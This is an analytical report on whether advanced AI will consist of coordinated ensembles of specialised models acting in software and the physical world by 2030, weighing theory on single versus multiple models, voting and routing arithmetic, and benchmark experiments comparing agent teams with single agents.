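# Will AI systems become coordinated ensembles of models acting in software and the physical world by 2030?

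## What the forecast says and what it requires

Most artificial intelligence in 2026 uses neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. A trained network is called a model. A language model produces text, a vision model labels or describes images, and a robot's motor network turns camera images into movements. Developers used to offer models mainly one at a time, as chatbots, but they now also connect models to databases, robots and each other. This practice has led to the forecast that by 2030, advanced AI will consist of several specialised models, coordinated to perceive, reason and act together in software and in the physical world.

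The forecast's wording has no particular source, but its ideas are common. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review article, defines agentic AI in nearly the same terms, as a system that perceives several kinds of input, plans, acts on its own and coordinates multiple agents under a central orchestrator. The AI search company Perplexity claims that models are specialising, which would support the forecast. The main rival view is that one general model will take over the work of specialised models, leaving little to coordinate.

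### The words in the forecast

An agent is a model run in a loop. It observes, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The action is often a tool call, a structured request to run a program, query a database or trigger a robot skill. The agent's harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, permissions and checks. A single-agent system is one agent that does a whole task in one running record, however many tools it uses. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that exchange messages.

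Official bodies have conflated agents with ensembles. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes definitions from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission under which AI is "agentic" only if it coordinates several agents. The paper calls this a mistake, because what a system can do to the world depends on its tool permissions and its loop, and hardly at all on how many language models it uses. If that is right, a report of successful agents is not enough to show that ensembles succeed.

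In this forecast, an ensemble is several separately trained models with different functions, working on one task under a coordinating process. Five copies of one language model with different instructions are therefore a multi-agent system but not an ensemble. Machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, reserve it for language models of equal status that are all candidates to answer the same query, and call an arrangement with distinct roles "collaboration". Engineers' looser usage matches the forecast's. For example, *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an orchestrator and a delegate with an ensemble of specialised agents.

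The orchestrator is the model or program that divides the task, assigns the parts, checks results and decides what happens next. *LIFE* (2026), a proposal for an agent framework, adds duties such as watching budgets, starting recovery after an error and deciding when to stop or escalate. The orchestrator does not have to be AI. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) allows it to be a human, a rule-based system or an agent, and *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) distinguishes systems in which a language model controls the flow from those in which ordinary Python code does.

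A router is a simpler orchestrator that only chooses which model receives a request. Chen and colleagues count routing as an ensemble method, but *SWRouter* (2026) distinguishes it from ensembling because a router picks one model and so avoids the cost of having several answer.

Embodiment is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, applies it to on-screen avatars, smart glasses and robots, but not to web agents without a visual form. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) includes both computer use and robot use under the term. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) limits it to systems with a physical body, such as an industrial arm or an unmanned vehicle.

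A forecast about the physical world needs a stricter test than "embodied". *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires a system to sense real physical conditions, intervene in them and use the outcome to guide what it does next. An avatar fails this test, but a traffic-management system that measures flows and retimes the signals could pass it without a body in the usual sense. A component on its own also fails, such as a world model that predicts how a scene will change but can't act on it.

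### The nearest dated statement

Two versions of IBM's roadmap for AI come closer to the forecast than anything else that gives dates. The April 2025 version, *AI roadmap* (2025), has a column headed "2030+", in which IBM expects its models to consist of modules with different cognitive abilities: perception, memory, emotion, reasoning and action. The same column calls the result "unified neural architectures", so the modules could as easily be parts of one general model as separate models working together. The chart also has a separate column for 2030, so "2030+" refers to the years after the forecast's deadline.

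IBM updated the roadmap in March 2026. Its entry for the current year, *AI transforms how work gets done* (2026), describes a shift from standalone chatbots to multi-agent systems that plan, act and adapt. In the update, IBM expects that IT systems will usually interact through agent-to-agent communication by 2028, and that platforms will observe and govern robots from several vendors by 2030. In a companion document, the *Hybrid Cloud Roadmap*, IBM expects agents to interact without human coordination by 2028.

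The newer dates are firmer but cover less. Communication between IT systems involves only software. A platform for governing mixed fleets of robots depends on firms owning such fleets, but it could work whether each robot runs on one model or several. IBM's *AI Roadmap* page presents its entries as goals that the company may change or withdraw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that IBM is turning its product watsonx Orchestrate into a control layer for agents from many vendors, which gives the company a commercial reason to expect demand for coordination.

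### Five claims and three versions

The forecast bundles five claims, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

1. Several models rather than one: the leading systems combine separately trained models with different functions. This is false if one general model does the work, even with a hundred tools.
2. Competent action in software: systems finish useful work in databases, browsers and code at a reliability that a firm will pay for.
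3. Competent action in the physical world: systems do the same with real objects and real machines, outside simulation.
4. One system spanning both: a single task crosses from software to the physical world and back without a person carrying information between the two.
5. Wide use by 2030.

The rival view includes everything on this list except the claim about several models. Ensembles could also be excellent by 2030 but act only in software. One reason, according to *AI 2030*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, is that software and mathematics have few experimental bottlenecks, while deployment in experimental fields depends on social choices that are hard to predict. *World-modelling and embodied AI*, an undated outlook from the Geneva foundation GESDA, gives a more cautious forecast, placing embodied AI mainly in simulation for the next five years.

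The forecast is less likely to come true than any one of its five claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about 33%. The claims are not independent, because a system that acts in both software and the physical world needs some competence in each. The true figure would therefore be higher than 33%, but still below 80%.

A weak version of the forecast would come true if paying customers at a handful of sites used systems in which an orchestrator coordinates separately trained models to complete tasks that span software and the physical world. The sites may be built for the purpose, as a warehouse might be, and people may stand by to handle exceptions.

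In the middle version of the forecast, this is ordinary practice in several industries. Firms can buy such a system from more than one supplier, the systems handle routine cases without a person approving each step, and most of them are ensembles rather than one general model with tools.

The strong version is the forecast read literally. In this version, the leading AI systems are normally ensembles and only rarely single general models, and the ensembles can operate in homes and on streets that nobody has prepared for them.

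"By 2030" is also ambiguous. It can mean before 1 January 2030, a little over three years from October 2026, or before the end of that year, a little over four. The end of 2030 is the fairer test, since a forecast that misses it has missed both deadlines. The choice of event matters more than the choice of date, because a demonstration, a first sale and wide use can be many years apart. The forecast's phrase "will consist of" describes wide use.

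### Why counting models is hard

A mixture-of-experts network, a common design for large language models, contains many sub-networks called experts. For each piece of input, a built-in selector activates only some of them, so only a subset of the parameters is used (*MoE Lens*, 2026). Studies differ on how far the experts specialise by subject. *MoE Lens* reports experts that favour one domain among English text, French questions and school mathematics, while *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites work in which the selection follows human subject areas only weakly. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examined three layers of one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that its experts specialise, but along much finer distinctions than subject areas.

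This dispute matters less to the forecast than it seems to. A mixture-of-experts network is one model, because its experts train together and nobody deploys one of them by itself.

Product names mislead in the other direction. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as four models and a router under one name. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chose between them, and a mini version of each model for users who had reached their usage limits. OpenAI said it planned to combine these capabilities in a single model. GPT-5 was a marginal ensemble because the router sent each request to one model, and the models differed more in speed and depth than in function.

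Tool calls can also hide the use of other models. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, one agent gets help from another by calling it as a tool, so an observer would see a single agent using tools. The second agent cannot distinguish the call from a person's request.

A workable rule is to count the separately trained networks that have different functions and contribute to the same task. Outsiders will often lack the information to apply it.

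### A damaged parcel

*Agentic Web* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that schedules a grocery delivery online while preparing a smart kitchen to receive it. Handling a returned parcel is a more ordinary example, and probably closer to what a company would pay for. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived in a crushed box, and sends it back.

| Step | What does it |
| --- | --- |
| Reads the message and plans the case | Language model, as orchestrator |
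| Finds the order, the price and the return label | Order database, through a tool call |
| Inspects the lamp when it reaches the returns desk | Camera and vision model |
| Decides between resale, repair and scrap | Language model, from the inspection result and the shop's rules |
| Moves the lamp to the right bin | Vision-language-action model driving a robot arm |
| Confirms that the lamp is in the bin | Scale and barcode scanner, read by an ordinary program |
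| Pays the refund | Payment program; a clerk approves sums above a limit |
| Tells the customer | Language model |

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Verification means using sensors or outputs to confirm that a step succeeded before the next one starts.

The system is an ensemble because it combines three models with several ordinary programs and sometimes a person. If the language model could also judge photographs, the system would need only two models. If one network could read the letter, inspect the lamp and move the arm, the rival view would be right, though the customer would notice no difference.

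The orchestrator could also be a short script that calls each part in a fixed order. That would still be an ensemble, but a brittle one, because the script can handle only what its programmer foresaw. If the photograph is blurred, a language model can request another angle without needing a rule for that case.

### What has to be true first

The forecast first requires a gain from coordination, because without one nobody has a reason to build ensembles. The obvious measure is the success rate of the ensemble minus that of the best single model at equal cost. This is easy to get wrong with robots, and *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that when two systems have the same score, one may have a better vision-language-action model while the other coordinates weaker skills and recovers from failures. A fair comparison of the coordinating part uses the same motor models, access to observations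 and number of permitted interactions. The tasks must also require coordination, but a single fixed policy can solve some robot benchmarks.

The forecast also requires reliability over many steps. The parcel case has eight steps. If each succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent and nothing catches them, the whole case succeeds about 66% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 92% of the time. Verification and recovery improve these rates, which is why the case includes a checking step. One suitable measure of reliability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A business that pays refunds would need a success rate far above 50%.

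Motor skill has to generalise beyond the objects and rooms in the training data. The Shanghai team proposes suitable measures for physical systems: task completion, robustness to disturbance, response time, use of resources and recovery from failure. The tests should use objects and places that are new to the system. The team also notes that the physical world cannot easily be reset. A robot that drops a lamp can't restore a saved state, as a software agent often can.

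The reasoning and control parts must work together, and they may not do so even if each works well by itself. *RobotWorld* (2026), a simulated test of agents that operate robots, found that agents could write elaborate routines for camera calibration and spatial estimation but then lost track of objects or mistook an unfinished task for a finished one. In the parcel case, that mistake would lead the system to issue a refund for a lamp that is lying on the floor.

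*Embodied Web Agents* (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to measure the link between software and physical action, by scoring the software half of a task, the physical half and the whole. Its roughly 1,500 tasks cross between websites and simulated or street-view surroundings, such as finding a recipe online and cooking it in a virtual kitchen. On the cooking tasks, GPT-4o, working from text descriptions, completed the web half 57% of the time, the physical half 10.5% and the whole 6.4%, compared with 77% for people. GPT-4o is an old model, so these scores are little guide to what systems can do in 2026.

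The team also sorted GPT-4o's cooking failures by cause and attributed 66.6% to problems moving between the two domains, as when the agent kept clicking through a recipe without starting to cook. The case for a separate linking problem depends on this classification of individual failures, because the scores alone don't show one. If success on each half were independent, the agent would complete both about 6.0% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

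*Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) reports a small test of the same thing on real robots. Of its 40 tasks, 32 combine physical action with connected devices or web services, and a human judge passes or fails each attempt as a whole.

Computing and hardware must also be affordable. The main measure is the cost per completed task, including the robot, its maintenance and the people who correct its mistakes, compared with the cost of having people do the job. IBM says in its March 2026 update that the model size needed for a given capability falls tenfold every nine to twelve months. Continuing at that rate to the end of 2030 would mean a more than ten-thousandfold reduction, which is a good reason to doubt that the trend will last that long. Smaller models also do not make robot arms cheaper. IBM acknowledges in the same update that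 building good agents is expensive and that good results are not guaranteed.

The last condition is permission to operate. Part of this is technical, because the harness must give each agent an identity and narrow access rights. IBM proposes short-lived identities and access tokens issued only when needed. Regulators, insurers, employers and customers decide the rest. Permission could be measured by the share of actions, by number and by value, that a system may take without a person approving each one. In the parcel example, that share depends on the refund limit above which the clerk has to step in.

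## Theoretical arguments for one model or several

Theory can show the conditions under which one model does better than several, or several do better than one, and a few of those conditions are simple enough to calculate. Which design will lead in 2030 also depends on prices, error rates and training methods that nobody knows yet, so theory alone can't settle it.

### The case for several models

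The idea that intelligence comes from many limited parts is decades old. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the human mind as many simple processes, which he called agents, that are not intelligent on their own. The forecast builds on this idea, but a language model is far more capable than one of Minsky's agents, so the book provides little evidence for the forecast.

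In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) turned the idea into a prediction about technology, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translation, with some developing new services. Earlier studies of very advanced AI had typically imagined a single rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler argued that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine focused ones, and that separate services can compete with and check each other. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of the conclusions.

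AI companies have mostly gone the other way since then. Singer and Garzino Demo point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that developers have organised their research around building the single most powerful general model, and that the standard benchmarks rank individual models.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues revived the services view at Google DeepMind. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. They also argue that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms choose cheaper models that are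 good enough. Even if the general model became much cheaper, a specialised one might still undercut it slightly.

The financial report is a weak example for the forecast, because one language model with a search tool, a document reader and a code tool could produce it. Tomašev and colleagues also allow the agents to be copies of one base model, and they would accept a patchwork that hires people for physical tasks as AGI in a weaker sense. A patchwork AGI could therefore arrive without the forecast coming true. Some of their evidence that single models have patchy skills is also out of date. They cite a time horizon below three hours for most models on software tasks, but the evaluation organisation METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

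People often defend specialised models by citing comparative advantage. In economics, someone who is better than everyone else at everything still gains by handing off some work, because their time is limited. The owner of a general model can run as many copies as they will pay for, so the only limit on the model's time is the price of computing. For AI, the argument is therefore only as strong as the price gap between the specialist and the generalist.

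Using several models also makes it possible to replace one part at a time. The shop that handles the returned lamp could buy a better vision model and keep its language model and robot arm. It would still have to test that the new model works with the other parts, but it would not have to retrain everything.

The last argument is that different models can check each other. Singer and Garzino Demo draw on a 2004 result by Hong and Page that on sufficiently difficult problems, a group of problem-solvers with different methods can be expected to outperform a group of experts, because another method can continue where one gets stuck. Diverse groups also keep investigating unpopular hypotheses. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, while a few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. A group can also give cautious work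 to some members and speculative work to others.

Singer and Garzino Demo do not count a mixture-of-experts network as a group in this sense, because its experts are trained jointly and acquire the same blind spots. They object similarly to a model that criticises its own answers, because if its training data lacked a fact about a chemical reaction, its internal critic will generally lack it too. They want models that differ in training data and architecture.

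Their subject is scientific discovery, where many wrong paths look promising, unlike in much commercial work, including handling most returned lamps. They also expect coordination between AI agents to add little overhead, which is too optimistic for agents that exchange a lot of text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) used in a debate where each agent reads the others' latest messages. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but if a typical answer is as long as the prompt, they use as many tokens as 35 independent answers.

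### The case for one model

Every message between models leaves out some information. Suppose a vision model inspects a boxed lamp and reports "box crushed, lamp intact", and a language model then tells a robot arm to lift the lamp by its base. If the base has a hairline crack that the vision model wasn't asked about, the arm will grip the lamp at the crack. A single network could use the image at every stage, and what it learned about cracks from photographs could help it decide where to grip.

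In *The Multimodal Mind*, a 2026 essay, Choudhary proposes such a network for text, images, video, speech and action. Before picking up a glass, it would generate a short prediction of the hand approaching and the fingers closing, and then generate movements to match. Choudhary complains that in current systems, different teams train the perception model, the planner and the controller on different data and only combine them afterwards.

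The design is less unified than it sounds, because each type of data gets its own complete set of weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Choudhary argues that video frames and motor commands have so little in common that they interfere with each other when they share weights. The sets connect only through attention, the operation that lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. Developers would train the sets in stages, ending with action because robot data is the scarcest. They would freeze each set before training the next so that new skills could not erode old ones.

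This is a borderline case for the rule of counting separately trained networks with different functions. It is better described as one model, because each new part is trained to use the internal states of the earlier parts and could not work without them. This direct access is an advantage over an ensemble, in which one model may have to reduce a scene to a sentence for another. However, a buyer could not easily replace one part with a competitor's.

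Supporters of general models often use the historical argument in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. A hand-designed division of labour between a planner, a perceiver and a controller looks like the kind of structure that Sutton expects general methods to outperform.

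Sutton's lesson is a limited guide to 2030. He objects to building in human knowledge, and that objection applies no more to an orchestrator that learned from experience how to divide work than to a single network. He also gives no timetable, and he grants that built-in structure always helps in the short term, which may include the next four years. Finally, his lesson depends on computing becoming cheaper, but Choudhary uses staged training because robot data is scarce. Cheaper computing relieves that shortage only if simulations are realistic enough to replace robot data.

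### Tran and Kiela's theorem

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue mathematically that, under a fixed budget of thinking tokens, a single agent that uses its context perfectly is at least as efficient as several agents, however they divide the work. Context here means all the information available to the agent, including its own earlier reasoning.

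Call the correct answer Y, the full context C, and the messages that agents pass to each other M. The agents write their messages from the context, so M is a function of C, possibly with some randomness. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount that knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Summarising a document cannot add information about the answer that was not in the document.

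Tran and Kiela then show that the lowest achievable error rate from the full context, C, is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages, M. Suppose an agent answers well after reading only the messages. A single agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself, apply the same rule to them, and be right exactly as often. It may also be able to answer more accurately by using the full context directly.

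The proof is sound, but it does not establish the full claim because it leaves out the thinking budget. Writing those messages to oneself uses tokens, and the proof compares the best possible predictors, however much computing they need. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same point about a closely related result of his own. He notes that talking cannot add information when all agents have the same evidence, but that this does not determine whether debate or independent sampling scores higher when both use the same number of tokens. That comparison requires experiments.

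Perfect use of context is also a strong assumption, since real models overlook things in long or noisy inputs. Tran and Kiela model this by supposing that the single agent works from a degraded version of C. The theorem ranks the full context above both the degraded context and the messages, but it doesn't establish which of those two is better. A team that filters the input well could therefore outperform a single agent, as happened in their tests when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones.

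The theorem also doesn't cover agents with private evidence. If three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd, they need to combine all three results, because any two give no information about the answer. A warehouse robot whose camera images never reach the head office similarly has evidence that other agents lack, although the firm could often fix that by sending the images to one model.

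The theorem's biggest gap for ensembles is that it covers only what is in the context, not what different networks have learned. A motor network trained on thousands of hours of robot movements can do things that a language model cannot, even if both receive the same picture. The best possible predictor would have those skills too, but it is not an available alternative to an ensemble. The argument is much stronger against splitting one language model into five copies than against combining a language model with a robot controller. Tran and Kiela tested only text questions and excluded tools and vision.

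### What a router has to achieve

Suppose that the work consists of two equal halves, and that each of two specialists succeeds on 90% of its own half and 50% of the other half. A router sends each task to the right specialist with probability r. The percentage of tasks that succeed is

90r + 50(1 − r) = 50 + 40r.

For the routed system to beat a generalist that scores 85% on everything, r must exceed 87.5%, and to beat one that scores 89%, r must exceed 97.5%. Even with a perfect router, the system cannot beat a generalist that scores above 90%. The router can be less accurate if the specialists have broader skills. If they scored 70% outside their own field, r would need to exceed only 75% for the system to beat the 85% generalist.

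Routing is easy when the specialists handle different kinds of input or output, because a photograph goes to the vision model and a movement to the robot controller. It's harder when several language models specialise by subject and a customer writes one letter about a refund, a warranty and an injury. The specialists in the forecast's ensembles mostly differ by input or output, so routing between them is easy.

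A designer can also keep the generalist in the ensemble and use a specialist only where the specialist does better. This removes the 90% ceiling, but the generalist is then part of the ensemble, so there is much less reason to call it a rival.

A lower score can be worth accepting if the specialists are cheaper. Suppose the generalist costs 10 cents a task and the specialists cost 1 cent, including the router, which is right 80% of the time. The specialists then score 82%. Over 100 tasks they save $9 but fail three more times than the generalist, so they are worth using only if a failure costs less than $3. A failure may cost less than that when the system is sorting email, but it probably costs more when the system refunds a customer and then loses the lamp.

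In these terms, Sutton argues that the generalist will rise above 85%. The specialists may rise above 90% too, since developers can make them by giving a new general model extra training in one field. The outcome in 2030 depends on the gap between the two, and the formula cannot be used to predict how that gap will change.

### Checking and retrying

A task with twenty steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, succeeds as a whole 36% of the time. Now add a checker that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the checker notices and the second attempt works:

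0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988.

The whole task then succeeds about 79% of the time, assuming that errors are independent, that the checker never rejects good work and that every action is reversible. The last three rows of the table each relax one of these assumptions and keep the other two.

| Case | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checker | 95% | 36% |
| Checker catches 80% of failures, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
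| Checker also rejects 10% of good steps | 98.3% | 71% |
| Retry works only half the time, because the cause remains | 97% | 54% |
| Five of the steps are irreversible | 95% on those five, 98.8% on the rest | 65% |

Errors that recur from the same cause do the most harm here. They are also likely in practice, because a robot that misjudged a shiny surface once will probably misjudge it again. Another model might not, which is an argument for an ensemble. But a scale under the bin or a set of software tests may catch errors better than a second model would, and a single agent can use those just as well, so a fair comparison gives both designs the same checker.

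Agents can also check each other by discussion, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a simple model of when this lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve, but agents that start at 80% fall to 78% after one round and keep falling. The model unrealistically assumes that these chances stay the same however many other agents are right. Still, it suggests that discussion will help strong models less than weak ones, unless strong models are also less likely to abandon a correct answer. An outside check that blocks most switches from right answers to wrong ones removes the problem.

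### Voting when models share errors

If voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. Voting works even with one model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that taking the majority among a model's repeated answers raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

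The gain shrinks when voters make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' being right, N voters behave roughly like

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) combines this effective number with a normal approximation to estimate how often the majority is right. For voters who are each right 70% of the time, it gives these results:

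| Correlation | Effective voters among 9 | Majority of 9 is right | Effective voters among 100 | Majority of 100 is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 84% | 9.2 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 76% | 3.3 | 78% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the extra 91 voters add about two percentage points. The approximation is rough for small panels, and correlation alone does not determine the outcome. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared influence pushes each voter's chance of being right below one half. If questions vary in difficulty but that chance never falls below one half, enough votes still reach the right answer. However, adding votes cannot eliminate the errors caused by a shared misconception.

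*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares a panel's actual vote with a simulated vote in which the members err independently on questions of the same difficulty. This separates errors the members share because a question is hard from errors they share for other reasons.

Language models seem to share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. If errors continue to overlap more as models become more accurate, voting among them will improve accuracy less. Shared errors are a smaller problem for an ensemble of a language model, a vision model and a robot controller, which seldom answer the same question, but they matter more when one of these models checks another's work.

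Voting does better on open-ended problems, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes, even when errors are substantially correlated. A shop could also require more than a simple majority before it pays a refund. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a way to set such thresholds when wrongly accepting is worse than wrongly rejecting, or the reverse, using a model calibrated on votes from 28 language models.

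*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of voting doing badly. On its multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an ensemble that could reliably recognise the correct answer would have beaten all its members.

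## Experiments comparing agent teams with a single agent

A team of agents uses part of its computing to exchange messages, so dividing the work has to improve results by more than that computing otherwise would have. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this trade-off by giving the same software tasks to a single agent and to teams with four different designs. In the main comparison, every agent in a team ran the same language model, and the designs differed in which agents could send messages to which others.

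- Independent: three agents each attempt the task alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents, checks what they return and can send them back for more, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and then settle on a joint answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator assigns the work, and the agents can also message each other.

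Comparing a team with a single agent is fair only if both have the same computing budget. If three agents each get the single agent's budget, the team uses three times as much computation, and the single agent might have done just as well with three attempts. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Under such a budget, every message between agents leaves fewer tokens for the task.

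The token matching seems to have been incomplete. Kim and colleagues report that single agents achieved about three times as much success per token as centralised teams, although the two succeeded on nearly the same share of tasks (46.6% and 46.3%). If their token totals had been equal, their success per token would have been about the same, so the teams probably wrote a good deal of text outside the matched budget. That would have favoured the teams, making their losses more convincing and their gains less convincing than under full matching.

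### Where teams won and lost

The experiment had 260 configurations, each combining one model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one design and one benchmark. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so the +80.8% for financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
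| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Email, calendars and other office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer administration by typed commands | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
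| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and team designs. The type of work therefore mattered far more than simply using a team.

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the sources in order tended to cover too few of them.

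The steps in a PlanCraft task have to happen in sequence. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and makes the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary and the other two wasted tokens.

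The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues tested each configuration on only 20 tasks, so each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

### The 45% rule

Teams tended to do better than a single agent where the single agent did badly, and worse where it did well. Out of 20 faults from SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5-nano fixed 1 alone and 7 as a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 15 alone and 14 as a team.

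Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 configurations to find where the change happens. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. Above that score, extra agents lower performance.

The benchmark averages follow this rule only loosely. Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than a single agent on WorkBench, where the single-agent score was 62.9%. Three of the four team designs scored lower than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34.4%.

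The threshold is also very uncertain. The 0.040 in the equation has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other number were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average score to two thirds of a standard deviation above it.

Another problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. Results on the same benchmark share tasks and difficulties, so they are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this clustering, the p-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They still describe the saturation effect as confirmed, citing a corrected p-value of 0.004, but that value belongs to the term for the single agent's score by itself. That term mainly shows that tasks a single agent does well on are also easier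 for teams.

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. The design it ranked first was the best one for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, however, it ranked the hybrid design first every time, although that design was never the best.

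The rule is still a useful warning against adding agents to a system that already works, but it is too weak to support a forecast that teams will stop helping once models pass a particular score.

### How teams multiply errors

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4.

These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of how much errors and coordination failures add to the work. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, so the teams failed roughly 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. In the fitted equation, the amplification factor had no clear effect of its own on performance.

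The ranking still makes sense, because an orchestrator that reads three answers can discard a bad one, while an independent team passes every mistake into the final output. Failures to use information established earlier fell from 16–25% with a single agent to 8% with a centralised team. But more messages did not always lead to more checking. The rate of misunderstandings and other coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

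### A test with customers

The 45% rule comes from benchmarks in which an agent receives a task and works without a user. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service. They registered their plan in advance and logged every later change, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the result. In about 7,950 conversations, a language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent had to follow a written policy, and its score depended mainly on whether the company's database or the customer's device ended in the right state.

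Yang and Shi used six models, all among the smaller and cheaper ones in their families. They compared a single agent with a centralised team of three copies: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent with sole access to tools, and a policy adviser. They first recorded how many tokens the single agent wrote, then limited the team to four times the number it wrote in a fairly long conversation. This limit applied to every conversation, whereas Kim and colleagues reported only a matched average.

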